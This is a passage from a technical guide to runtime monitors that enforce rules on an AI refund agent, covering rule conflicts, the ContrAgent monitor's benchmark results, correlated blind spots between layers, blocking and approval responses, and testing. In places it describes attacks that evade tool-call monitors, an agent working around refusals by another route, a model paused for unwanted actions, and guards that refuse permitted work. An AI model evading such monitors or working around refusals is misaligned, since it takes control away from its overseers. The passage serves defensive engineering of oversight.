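Rule T can limit the loss in a case that rule I wasn't designed for. Suppose an import error stores the prices of new orders in cents, and the monitor reads them as dollars. A $60 kettle then has a recorded price of $6,000, and rule I would permit a refund of up to that amount. Rule T still stops the agent at $500 in any 24 hours, because it adds up payments and doesn't use the order's price. The agent could still wrongly refund $500 on a $60 order, but the loss is at most $3,500 if nobody notices the error for a week.

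This works only because T and I use different data. If the shop had set T's limit at 5% of the day's sales and computed the sales from the same order records, the error would have raised both limits a hundredfold.

### Rules that leave no permitted action

*VEPA* (2026) defines two rules as conflicting if they give opposite decisions on at least one event. "Any refusal wins" settles every such conflict, though not always as the rule author intended. It doesn't help when the rules together block everything useful the agent could do.

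A single rule can cause this. When Yu and colleagues had a small open-weight model extract rules from τ²-bench's retail policy, it turned "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. No conversation could get past that rule. Their program repairs such a rule by exempting the authentication tools. A larger model made a related mistake with the airline policy, writing an authentication rule for all 14 tools although the airline agent has no tool that can authenticate anyone.

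Structural defects appeared in 29 of the model's 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of its 53 for the retailer. Some defective rules required confirmation for harmless lookups, and others read arguments that the tool doesn't have.

Yu and colleagues check each rule separately for deadlocks, and they point out that two rules can each pass the check and still block each other. For example, the shop might forbid the refund agent from looking up orders before a login, to protect customers' privacy, while somebody else forbids logins before an order lookup, to make sure the agent authenticates the right person. Each rule is reasonable, but together they prevent the agent from ever doing either action.

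A short procedure finds such deadlocks among "A before B" rules:

1. Start with an empty set of actions.
2. Add every action whose required earlier actions are all in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

Any action that never enters the set can never happen. With both of the shop's rules, the set stays empty, because login requires an earlier lookup, and lookup and refund each require an earlier login. Without the rule that logins need a lookup, login enters the set first, followed by lookup and refund. "Never B after A" rules can also make actions impossible, and finding those cases requires searching the agent's possible states.

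If two rules demand contradictory conditions for one tool, Yu and colleagues' program resolves the conflict by detaching both rules from the tool. The tool works again, but neither rule applies to it. For a tool that pays out money, it would be safer to reject the whole rule set until somebody fixes the conflict.

### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) puts limits and sequences into the same formulas. Its monitor, ContrAgent, grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work, so both have a stake in the results.

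In ContrAgent, each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent's behavior. For a refund agent, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

#### Counts and limits in a formula

Temporal logic has difficulty with numbers, so ContrAgent keeps the arithmetic outside the formula. Before each call, the monitor updates its counters and tests comparisons such as "at most two transfers so far". It passes only the true-or-false results to an automaton, which stays finite because it never stores the count. The rule "never more than two transfers" is then written as □(transfers ≤ 2).

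One contract can combine a rule about the order of actions with a limit on an amount. In an example from the paper, the agent must get approval before issuing any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, the order is right but "amount ≤ 42" is false, so the monitor refuses the call.

ContrAgent would need some additions to check the refund agent's rules. It can count calls and the tokens (chunks of text) the model has used, and measure the time since an event. But none of its listed tests adds up amounts, its counters cover only one session, and its comparisons use fixed numbers. Rule T needs a dollar total across sessions, and rule I has to compare the refund with the price of the order.

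ContrAgent checks each contract separately and refuses a call if any contract fails. It also removes refused calls from its record of the trace, so its call counts exclude them. A limit on refusals would therefore need a separate log.

#### Searching for conflicting contracts

Before the contracts go into use, ContrAgent checks whether any trace could satisfy all their assumptions and guarantees at once. If none could, it lists every minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of contracts that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. Suppose the shop has three rules for sessions in which a customer has returned an order:

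- The agent must refund the order before the session ends.
- The agent must ask the manager before any refund.
- The agent must never contact the manager.

Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are impossible. Comparing pairs would miss this conflict, whereas the search would report all three as one core. The search also takes arithmetic into account, so it detects that a count can't be both at most 5 and above 7. If the assumptions in a core exclude each other, ContrAgent doesn't report a conflict, because those contracts never apply together.

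Rules can pass this search and still leave the agent with no permitted action. ContrAgent supports rules about the agent's next action. Suppose one rule requires a refund immediately after the agent accepts a return, and another forbids any refund before the manager's approval. The sequence "approval, acceptance, refund" satisfies both, so the search finds no conflict. But if the agent accepts a return before it has approval, the approval rule blocks the refund and the next-action rule blocks everything else, including a request for approval.

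The mistake was to allow the acceptance. Each rule could still be satisfied on its own after that, one by an immediate refund and the other by no refund, so a monitor that checks them separately finds no violation. A monitor that checks whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules together, as Agent-C does, would block the acceptance until the manager had approved. The shop could also replace "next action" with "within a day", which leaves time to ask the manager.

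#### Results on SOPBench

SOPBench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking, hotels and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure and a label for whether that procedure permits the customer's request. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model.

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused | Added time per task |
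|---|---|---|---|
| No policy and no monitor | 91% | 32% | None |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The unguarded agent never saw the policy, so its 32% doesn't measure disobedience. The prompt and the second model both made the agent refuse most forbidden requests, but also many permitted ones. ContrAgent avoided nearly all of that loss on permitted tasks. Its biggest drop was in healthcare, from 90% to 83%, where the agent could have retried after a refusal but didn't.

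The gap grew with the number of constraints in the procedure. Each cell gives the share of permitted tasks completed, then the share of forbidden tasks refused.

| Constraints | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Second model | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93% / 79% | 87% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 78% / 100% |
| 3–4 | 82% / 44% | 62% / 98% | 26% / 98% | 77% / 100% |
| 5–6 | 84% / 29% | 73% / 83% | 12% / 100% | 86% / 100% |
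| 7–9 | 90% / 10% | 48% / 90% | 12% / 100% | 83% / 92% |
| 10 or more | 100% / 0% | 18% / 84% | 6% / 96% | 100% / 100% |

When a policy had one or two constraints, putting it in the prompt worked better than ContrAgent on permitted tasks and equally well on forbidden ones. A monitor seems worth adding once a policy is too long for the model to apply reliably. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached that point sooner. With the policy in the prompt, it refused only 45% of forbidden requests. ContrAgent raised that to 98%, but the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%.

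The contracts came from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for its labels, so the test shows how well ContrAgent enforces correct rules, not how hard those rules are to write. The 98% is also hard to reconcile with another result. When Xiao and colleagues replayed the contracts on 5,435 recorded runs that broke the procedures, the contracts caught only about 75% of them, and only 54.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs. If the contracts had caught 54.7% of the unguarded agent's errors in the live test, the refusal rate would have been about 69%. The paper attributes the missed runs to requirements that the contracts don't cover, but that doesn't explain why the live test went so much better.

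Xiao and colleagues also report that ContrAgent's contracts caught 87% of the unsafe agent records in the R-Judge collection, and that 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules fired for 23.6% of the unsafe cases in the same collection. Xiao and colleagues derived their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, so the result may not carry over to other records, but it suggests that rules written for a known set of risks can catch far more unsafe cases than general rules.

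### False alarms add up

If any refusal wins, every new rule adds its own false alarms. Suppose ten rules each fire on 1% of harmless runs. If they fire independently, the share of harmless runs on which at least one fires is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If the ten rules never fired on the same run, the share would be 10%, and if they always fired together, it would be 1%. The estimate that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case of 10%.

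False alarms also add up across the calls in a session. If the false alarm rate is 0.4% per call, a session with 25 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that roughly 10% of its sessions included a refusal, though some of those refusals were presumably correct.

One badly fitting rule can dominate the total. On τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues measured the share of tasks that Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, completed four times out of four without breaking any of their rules. The share was zero in all three domains, because the policies forbid the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude did both in nearly every run. Without that rule, the shares were 59%, 26% and 19%. A shop should therefore track how often each rule fires, as well as the total.

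Requiring two checks to agree has the opposite effect. Auto mode blocks an action only if a quick check flags it and a slower one confirms the problem. Anthropic found that adding the slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a sample of 52. That may be a good trade for a coding agent that would otherwise keep interrupting its user, but it would be a poor one for I and S, because a refund that broke only one of the two rules would be allowed.

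### Do layers of rules add protection?

Suppose a harmful run has to get past three layers of checks, which miss 20%, 30% and 40% of harmful runs. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%.

If the other two layers also miss every run that the best layer misses, the share that all three miss is 20%, and the two weaker layers add nothing. The individual miss rates don't determine which case applies. They are also compatible with no joint misses, if each layer misses different runs.

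A small group of runs that defeats every layer is enough to spoil the independent estimate. Suppose 10% of harmful runs are like trace E, where the customer invents the reason for her refund, and no layer can detect them. To keep the same overall miss rates, the layers must miss 11%, 22% and 33% of the remaining runs. If those misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.22 × 0.33 ≈ 10.7%.

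A fourth layer that also misses 40% would lower the joint miss rate only to about 10.2%, because it can't detect the 10% that the other three miss either. If the layers were fully independent, the fourth would cut the joint miss rate from 2.4% to just under 1%.

The refund agent's rules share several things that could fail:

| Shared cause | Example of a failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One log | A refund bypasses the monitor and never appears in the log | I, T and S never check it |
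| One order record | A record gives the wrong price and the wrong owner | I and S accept a bad refund |
| One author | The author forgets that store credit is a kind of refund | I, T and S all ignore store credit |
| One clock | The monitor's clock jumps ahead by a day | T forgets the day's refunds |

A fault that affects several rules doesn't always weaken all of them. For example, if S accepts a login for only 30 minutes, a clock that jumps ahead makes T too lenient but S stricter, because every login looks old. If the clock stops instead, S accepts old logins, but old refunds never drop out of T's count.

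Published results include clear examples of shared blind spots. The four monitoring programs that fired on equally many STAC attacks all applied the same rules, so running all four would probably have caught few more attacks than running one. When Xiao and colleagues replayed attacks from AgentDojo, 82% of those that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Such an attack might, for instance, change only the agent's reply to the user. Yu and colleagues also found a failure of this kind in their AgentDojo tests. A second set of rules on tool calls would miss these attacks too.

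Layers that use different information are more likely to catch each other's misses. Claude Code has one program that scans tool outputs for planted instructions and another that judges the agent's actions without seeing those outputs. Anthropic argues that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either alone. This is plausible because planted instructions that the scanner misses never reach the second program. However, Anthropic gives error rates only for the second program, not for the two combined.

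A developer can test the claim by running every layer on the same harmful runs, without stopping at the first refusal, and counting the runs that all of them miss. Suppose an existing layer misses 40 of 200 runs and a new one misses 60. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 12 runs. If both actually miss 30, the new layer catches only 10 of the existing layer's 40 misses, or 25%, even though it catches 70% of harmful runs overall. The 25% better indicates whether the new layer is worth its extra false alarms.

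## Choosing the response when a rule fires

After the monitor has combined its rules into one verdict, it has to act on that verdict. Refusing the call is only one option.

| Response | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Lets the call through and logs that the rule fired | A log the agent can't change, and somebody who reads it |
| Warn | Lets the call through and alerts a person | Enough time to act before the harm is done |
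| Slow down | Delays the call, or limits how fast others follow | Actions that can wait |
| Ask a person | Holds the call until somebody decides | A person who is available and has the facts |
| Refuse | Blocks the call and lets the agent continue | A check before the tool runs, and a useful message |
| Replace | Runs a different call instead | A substitute that is certain to be acceptable |
| Stop the run | Ends the agent's work | A point where nothing is half done |
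| Withdraw credentials | Cancels the agent's access to a system | Separate credentials for each agent |

Withdrawing credentials is the only response that also works on actions that bypass the monitor. If the payment provider's statement shows a refund that the monitor never checked, refusing later calls won't help, so the shop has to cancel whichever credentials were used to issue the refund.

It's usually better for the monitor to refuse a call and let the agent propose a corrected one than to replace the call. In trace A, the agent proposes an $80 refund on a $60 order. The monitor could pay $60 instead, but the agent may already have promised the customer $80, and it will go on to confirm the wrong amount unless the monitor reports the change.

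### Matching the response to the rule

The right response depends on whether the shop could undo the action, how likely the action is to be wrong, and how much harm a delay would do. A missing reason code needs only a log entry, because staff can add the code later. A refund to a stranger is hard to recover, so the monitor has to act before the payment.

| Rule | What it means when the rule fires | Response |
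|---|---|---|
| **I** | The refund is wrong, unless the order record is | Refuse |
| **S** | The refund isn't allowed yet | Refuse, and have the customer log in |
| **T** | The refund may well be honest | Hold it, and ask the manager |

Rules of the same kind often call for similar responses. When an invariant fires, there is usually little doubt about the violation, so the monitor can refuse the action. When an "A before B" rule fires, the agent can often do A and then try B again, but retrying is pointless after a "never B after A" rule fires, because A has already happened. A threshold rule often fires on harmless activity, so delaying the action or asking a question is more suitable than refusing outright.

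### Holding a refund until its approval arrives

A monitor that can hold a call and release it later can enforce some rules that a stop-only monitor can't. Suppose every refund above $200 needs the manager's approval, which may come before or after the agent requests the refund. A run with an unapproved refund breaks this rule but obeys it once the approval arrives, so the rule is not a safety property.

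| Order of events | Monitor that can only stop | Monitor that can hold calls |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, then refund | Pays | Pays |
| Refund, then approval | Stops at the refund, although the run would have obeyed the rule | Pays when the approval arrives |
| Refund, no approval | Stops at the refund | Never pays |

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the theory behind this. It models a monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program proposes and outputs the actions that take effect. A truncation automaton can only pass actions on or stop the program. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, while an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do both, so it can drop the refund when the agent proposes it and add it back after the approval.

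A monitor should be sound, which means that the actions that take effect always obey the rule. It should also be transparent, which means that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. A monitor that refuses everything is sound but not transparent. Holding a refund until it is approved changes "refund, approval" into "approval, refund", so it is transparent only if the shop treats the two sequences as equivalent. The shop can do so here because the customer gets the same money a little later.

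Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can decide from a finite run. The automaton holds back actions until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them.

This works only if the program keeps running while the monitor holds its actions. An agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. Suppose the refund agent asks for approval by sending the manager the payment's reference number, which the payment system creates when the payment is made. The monitor holds the payment until the manager approves it, but the agent can't ask for approval without the number, so neither can proceed.

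For programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues define a stricter standard, which requires the monitor to let each action of a valid run through before checking the next. Under this standard, all four automata can enforce only safety properties if the program can propose any actions in any order. This fits Schneider's view that replacing a forbidden step is "not materially different" from stopping the program.

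When a rule stops a refund, it's safer for the monitor to return "held for approval" at once than to report that the refund was paid. After a false report, the agent might tell the customer that her money was on its way. The agent may act differently after a hold than it would have after a payment, so the monitor is no longer fully transparent, but the agent can tell the customer the truth and finish the conversation. A separate program can send the confirmation when the shop pays.

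The facts may change while the monitor holds a refund. Another agent might refund the same order, for example, so the monitor has to check I again just before releasing the refund. If a login counts for only 30 minutes, the monitor can instead check S when the agent proposes the refund and store the result with the proposal. A customer who was logged in when she asked shouldn't have to log in again because the manager took three hours to answer.

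There are actions no monitor can add. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an action that needs a password the monitor doesn't have. The monitor therefore can't satisfy S by logging the customer in, though it could send her a login link.

### Stopping in the middle of an action

Suppose the payment system sends a customer a $60 refund, and the agent then adds the amount to the shop's ledger. If the monitor stops the run between these steps, the customer has her $60 but the ledger shows no refund. If rule I reads the refunded amount from that ledger, it will allow another $60, so stopping the agent has made an overpayment possible.

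A stopped run can also leave a record locked. Ligatti and colleagues describe a program that acquires a resource, uses it and releases it, under a rule that allows at most one use. If a monitor stops the program at the second use, the program never releases the resource. An insertion automaton can add the release and then stop the program. Similarly, once an order's record is correct, the shop's monitor should release the lock on the order before ending the run.

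To repair a half-finished refund, the shop can either complete the missing step or run a compensating action, which cancels the effect of an earlier step, such as subtracting a reserved amount after a failed payment. A completed payment is much harder to compensate for because the customer has to send the money back, so completing the ledger entry is the better repair. It also helps to put easily reversed steps first, as the monitor does when it reserves the amount before paying.

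The monitor or another ordinary program should carry out these repairs, because the agent may have caused the stop. The repair program needs its own credentials so that it still works after the agent's access is withdrawn.

A monitor can avoid many of these repairs by waiting for a safe stopping point, where no action is half done. Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, reach one at the end of each scan cycle, in which they read sensors, compute commands and send them. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a monitor that, after a violation, suppresses the controller's remaining actions until the end of the cycle and then inserts a safe sequence. The monitor in *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020) can also insert actions only at the end of a cycle.

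The refund agent can safely stop after it records a refund in the ledger and before it issues the next one. A stop order should block new refunds immediately but let the agent record any payment it has already sent.

### The message to the agent

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the refusal includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to try to get around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to retry once, and the session continues.

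Instructing the agent when a rule fires may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Rules about effects rather than tool names help because the same rule covers both approaches. Agents can also give up too early, as in ContrAgent's healthcare tests.

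A good message therefore tells the agent what it may do next:

- **I:** "This order has $60 left to refund, to the original card only."
- **S:** "The order's owner has to log in before you request this refund again."
- **T:** "The manager will review this refund. Do not request it again."

The message for T leaves out the running total because the agent might repeat it to a customer, and a thief could use it to keep each claim just under the limit.

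The limit on retries should depend on the rule too. After S fires, a retry makes sense only if somebody has logged in since. After I fires, the agent needs to change the amount or the payment method before retrying. If it keeps guessing, the limit on repeated refusals by I catches it. If the agent repeats a refund request that T is holding, the monitor should return the status of the existing request. Otherwise, the manager might approve the same refund twice.

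### When the monitor is unavailable

A check can end without a verdict because the monitor is down or can't read the facts it needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records "unknown" separately from "violation" but blocks the action in both cases. When they used it with one agent, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

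Some actions should fail open, meaning they go ahead when the monitor can't produce a verdict, because blocking everything isn't always the safe choice.

| Action | Without a verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order | Refuse | The money is hard to recover, and most refunds can wait |
| Change a customer's email address | Refuse | A thief could use the new address to log in |
| Read the shop's returns policy | Allow | It can't do much harm |
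| Freeze an account after a reported theft | Allow and record | A delay helps the thief, and staff can unfreeze the account |

The software that runs the tools needs this list in advance, because a monitor that is down can't send it instructions. If only the monitor holds the payment system's password, refunds fail closed automatically.

After a restart, the monitor should also rebuild T's total from the payment system's records before it allows refunds again. Otherwise, the agent could spend a second $500. Missing a login is a smaller problem, since the customer can log in again.

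If a manager doesn't answer, the verdict is also missing, so the refund should stay unpaid. After a set time, such as four hours, the request should pass to another member of staff.

### What infusion pumps show about overrides

Hospitals have long used limits that people may override. A smart infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a programmed rate, compares each dose with preset limits. A nurse can confirm a dose above a soft limit but not one above a hard limit.

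Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analyzed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts on average. Hard-limit alerts made up only about 7% of all alerts, but 68% of those that led staff to reprogram the pump. That comparison flatters hard limits, because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a reprogramming. The records also can't show whether any patient would have come to harm. (Souza and colleagues work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.)

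Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied one hospital's newborn intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016.

| Limit | Attempts to exceed it | Overridden | Canceled or reprogrammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum | 10,168 | 8,075 (79%) | 2,093 |
| Hard maximum | 160 | 0 | 160 |

Staff overrode most of the soft-limit alerts, but those alerts still led to 13 times as many changes as the hard limit did. The hard limit stopped some extreme doses, up to 29 times the maximum, but also some harmless actions. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of the 160 attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other 5, the nurse had apparently set a high rate to fill the tubing quickly.

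Alerts also came in clusters. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of them. A product recall could cause a similar cluster at the shop, which is another reason to raise T's limit temporarily beforehand.

Hard limits could also be bypassed. About 13% of infusions in the newborn unit ran in a basic mode without dose limits, and some canceled infusions may have restarted in that mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who still want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Similarly, the shop's manager can pay customers by hand through a staff system.

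A dose can be within the pump's limits and still be wrong for the patient. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey by Husch and colleagues, who found 37 errors in infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. They estimated that smart pumps without a connection to other systems would have prevented only one error. Such pumps can't check an infusion against the doctor's prescription. Rule I has an advantage over them because it reads the price of the actual order.

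The override rates themselves probably don't apply to the shop. Nurses often have good reasons to exceed a soft limit, such as adjusting a dose to a patient's response, and they have information about the patient that the pump lacks. The nurse who programs the dose can also override the alert, whereas the refund agent must never be able to override its own rules. Only the manager should be able to override T, for one named refund at a time, and the log should include the reason. Frequent overrides are then a reason to review the limit.

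### Designing approval requests

People who approve agents' actions miss many dangerous ones. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

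Anthropic now reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier article, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. People may pay more attention to a plan than to a permission prompt, though they may also reject plans over matters of taste unrelated to safety.

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information, for example because it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script would do.

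Better information seems to help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half about unsafe actions. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from invoice data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
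|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a busy manager would.

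For the seventh refund in trace B, the approval prompt should show that the refund would bring the 24-hour total to $560, against a limit of $500, and list the six earlier refunds with their customers and reasons. "Approve an $80 refund?" alone leaves out why approval is needed. The list would help the reviewer distinguish six complaints about one batch of kettles from six refunds to accounts that all changed their email address the day before. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action, and asking for extra confirmation if not.

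The shop can also keep the number of requests low. If the agent makes two honest refunds a day, asking the manager about every one would produce about 730 requests a year. If each refund is $80, T would hold an honest one about once every 41 days, so the manager would get about nine requests a year and have time to read each one properly.

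## Testing the rules before and after they go live

The shop should test its rules in four steps before they control every refund. The cheapest test comes first.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short traces with known verdicts | Whether the code does what the rule's author meant | How often the rule fires in real work |
| Replay of recorded runs | How often the rule would have fired on past work | What the agent would have done after a refusal |
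| A period of logging without blocking | How often the rule fires on current work, with live records | What the agent does after a refusal |
| Enforcement on a share of the work | How the agent and the customers react to refusals | Whether the rule catches harm too rare to turn up in the trial |

### Short traces with known verdicts

Traces A to E make a first set of tests. Rule I must fire on A, rule T on the seventh refund in B, and rule S on C. No rule may fire on D or E. E is worth including because a new version that fires on it would probably also refuse honest customers like the one in D.

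These five traces miss many mistakes. If all the refunds in B fall on one calendar day, a version of T that resets at midnight passes. A version of S that lets Alice's login cover Bob's order also passes. The developer therefore adds a trace for each plausible mistake.

| Trace | Correct verdict | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Two $60 refunds on one $60 order | I fires at the second | I compares only the amount with the price |
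| $480 refunded, then $20 more | Quiet | T fires at the limit instead of above it |
| $480 refunded at 23:50, then $80 at 00:10 | T fires | The window resets at midnight |
| A failed login, then a refund | S fires | S counts attempts |
| Alice logs in, then a refund on Bob's order | S fires | S keeps one bit for all customers |
| A refund on an order with no recorded price | The monitor refuses | The rule fails open |
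| $400 refunded, then two $80 refunds at the same moment | T stops one of them | The monitor doesn't lock the total |

To check the tests, the developer deliberately puts each mistake into a copy of the monitor and confirms that the copy gives the wrong verdict on at least one trace. Programmers call this mutation testing. Someone other than the rule's author should write the expected verdicts, or the author's misunderstanding of the policy will appear in both the rule and the verdicts.

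### Replay of recorded runs

Replay applies the rules to old traces without running the agent again. For rule I, the developer has to restore each order record to its state just before the call. If the shop refunded a $60 order in March, today's record has $60 in the "already refunded" field. Checking the March refund against today's record gives 60 + 60 > 60, so rule I fires on a valid refund.

T has a different problem, because a recorded run includes actions that the rule would have stopped. Suppose the agent in trace B then paid an eighth refund, of $20. With T in force, the seventh refund would have waited for the manager, leaving the total at $480, and the eighth would have passed because it brought the total to exactly $500. If the replay counts the seventh refund as paid, the total reaches $580 and T fires again. The replay program should leave out any action the rules would have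 stopped.

Even then, the developer can't know whether the agent would have proposed the $20 refund, because replay doesn't show what the agent would do after a block. Kekatos and colleagues therefore treat their benign firing rate as a count of harmless runs that a monitor would have interrupted. The number of failed tasks could be lower.

Replay also needs many harmless runs. If a rule never fires in *n* harmless runs, its true rate of firing on harmless runs could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The AgentDojo replay had 123 harmless runs, which gives an upper limit of 2.4% for a rule that never fired on them. Showing that a rule fires on fewer than one harmless run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless runs with no firings. The developer should also keep some runs aside for testing while writing the rule, because a rule tends to do well on the cases it was based on.

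A developer can find out what happens after a block by rerunning the agent in a copy of the original situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a test. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods because it had taken unwanted actions. OpenAI then recreated a small set of those situations and ran the model in them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

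OpenAI adds that the model didn't necessarily try the same thing again, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. So a clean rerun, one without misbehavior, may be due to chance. If an agent misbehaves in 30% of reruns without a monitor, five reruns in a row will be clean by chance about 17% of the time. Each situation therefore needs many reruns, both with and without the monitor.

### Logging without blocking, then limited enforcement

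In the third test, the monitor checks every live call and logs its verdict but doesn't block anything. This reveals faults that old traces don't show, such as a login record that arrives late or an order lookup that takes ten seconds. Harmful calls also go ahead, so the shop has to keep its earlier protection in place, for instance by having staff approve each refund. Somebody also has to read the alarms and decide which were right.

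Two weeks of this may provide very little evidence about a rule that rarely fires. If T would hold an honest refund about once every 41 days, as estimated earlier, it has only about a 29% chance of holding at least one in two weeks.

OpenAI has used an after-the-fact monitor for its own staff's coding agents on a much larger scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none from real use triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but it can't reveal cases that both the monitor and employees missed.

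For the fourth test, the shop might enforce the rules for a random 5% of customers. It should randomize by customer rather than by call, so that someone who starts a new conversation stays in the same group. It then compares the two groups on refunds completed, retries, complaints, and refunds that staff paid by hand. Throughout the trial, T has to add up refunds from all customers, even though it holds refunds only for the trial group.

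This trial can't measure how well the rules detect rare harm. With 1,000 conversations a day, a 5% trial group gets 50, so if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the group will include one about every 20 days. Measuring detection therefore requires planted violations. Rule I could reasonably go to full enforcement sooner than the others, because it should almost never refuse a valid refund and a slow rollout would leave most orders unprotected.

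### When harm is rare

The detection rate and the benign firing rate don't determine how many alarms are right. That also depends on how common harm is. If *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the benign firing rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are right as

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Take 100,000 runs of which 100 are harmful, or 1 in 1,000.

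| Detection | Benign firing | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 70.1% | 29.3% | 70 | 29,271 | 0.24% |

In the first row, 11 of every 12 alarms are false even though the rule looks excellent, because there are 999 harmless runs for every harmful one. The second row has the rates of the general approval rules in the AgentDojo replay.

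Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how often alarms would be right in programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined an office that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if a program detects every intrusion, it must fire on no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. If it fires on one in 1,000, about 2% are right. Axelsson expected the person in charge to soon learn to ignore the alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

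Better detection hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct. In the first row, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases that share from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the rate at which the rule fires on benign activity from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 47%.

Harm may be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which (about 1 in 23,500) had led to unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A rule that caught 90% of harmful runs and fired on 1% of harmless ones would have raised about five true alarms and 1,410 false ones. These runs tested hacking ability, so the rate doesn't apply to refunds.

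#### Which rules may block

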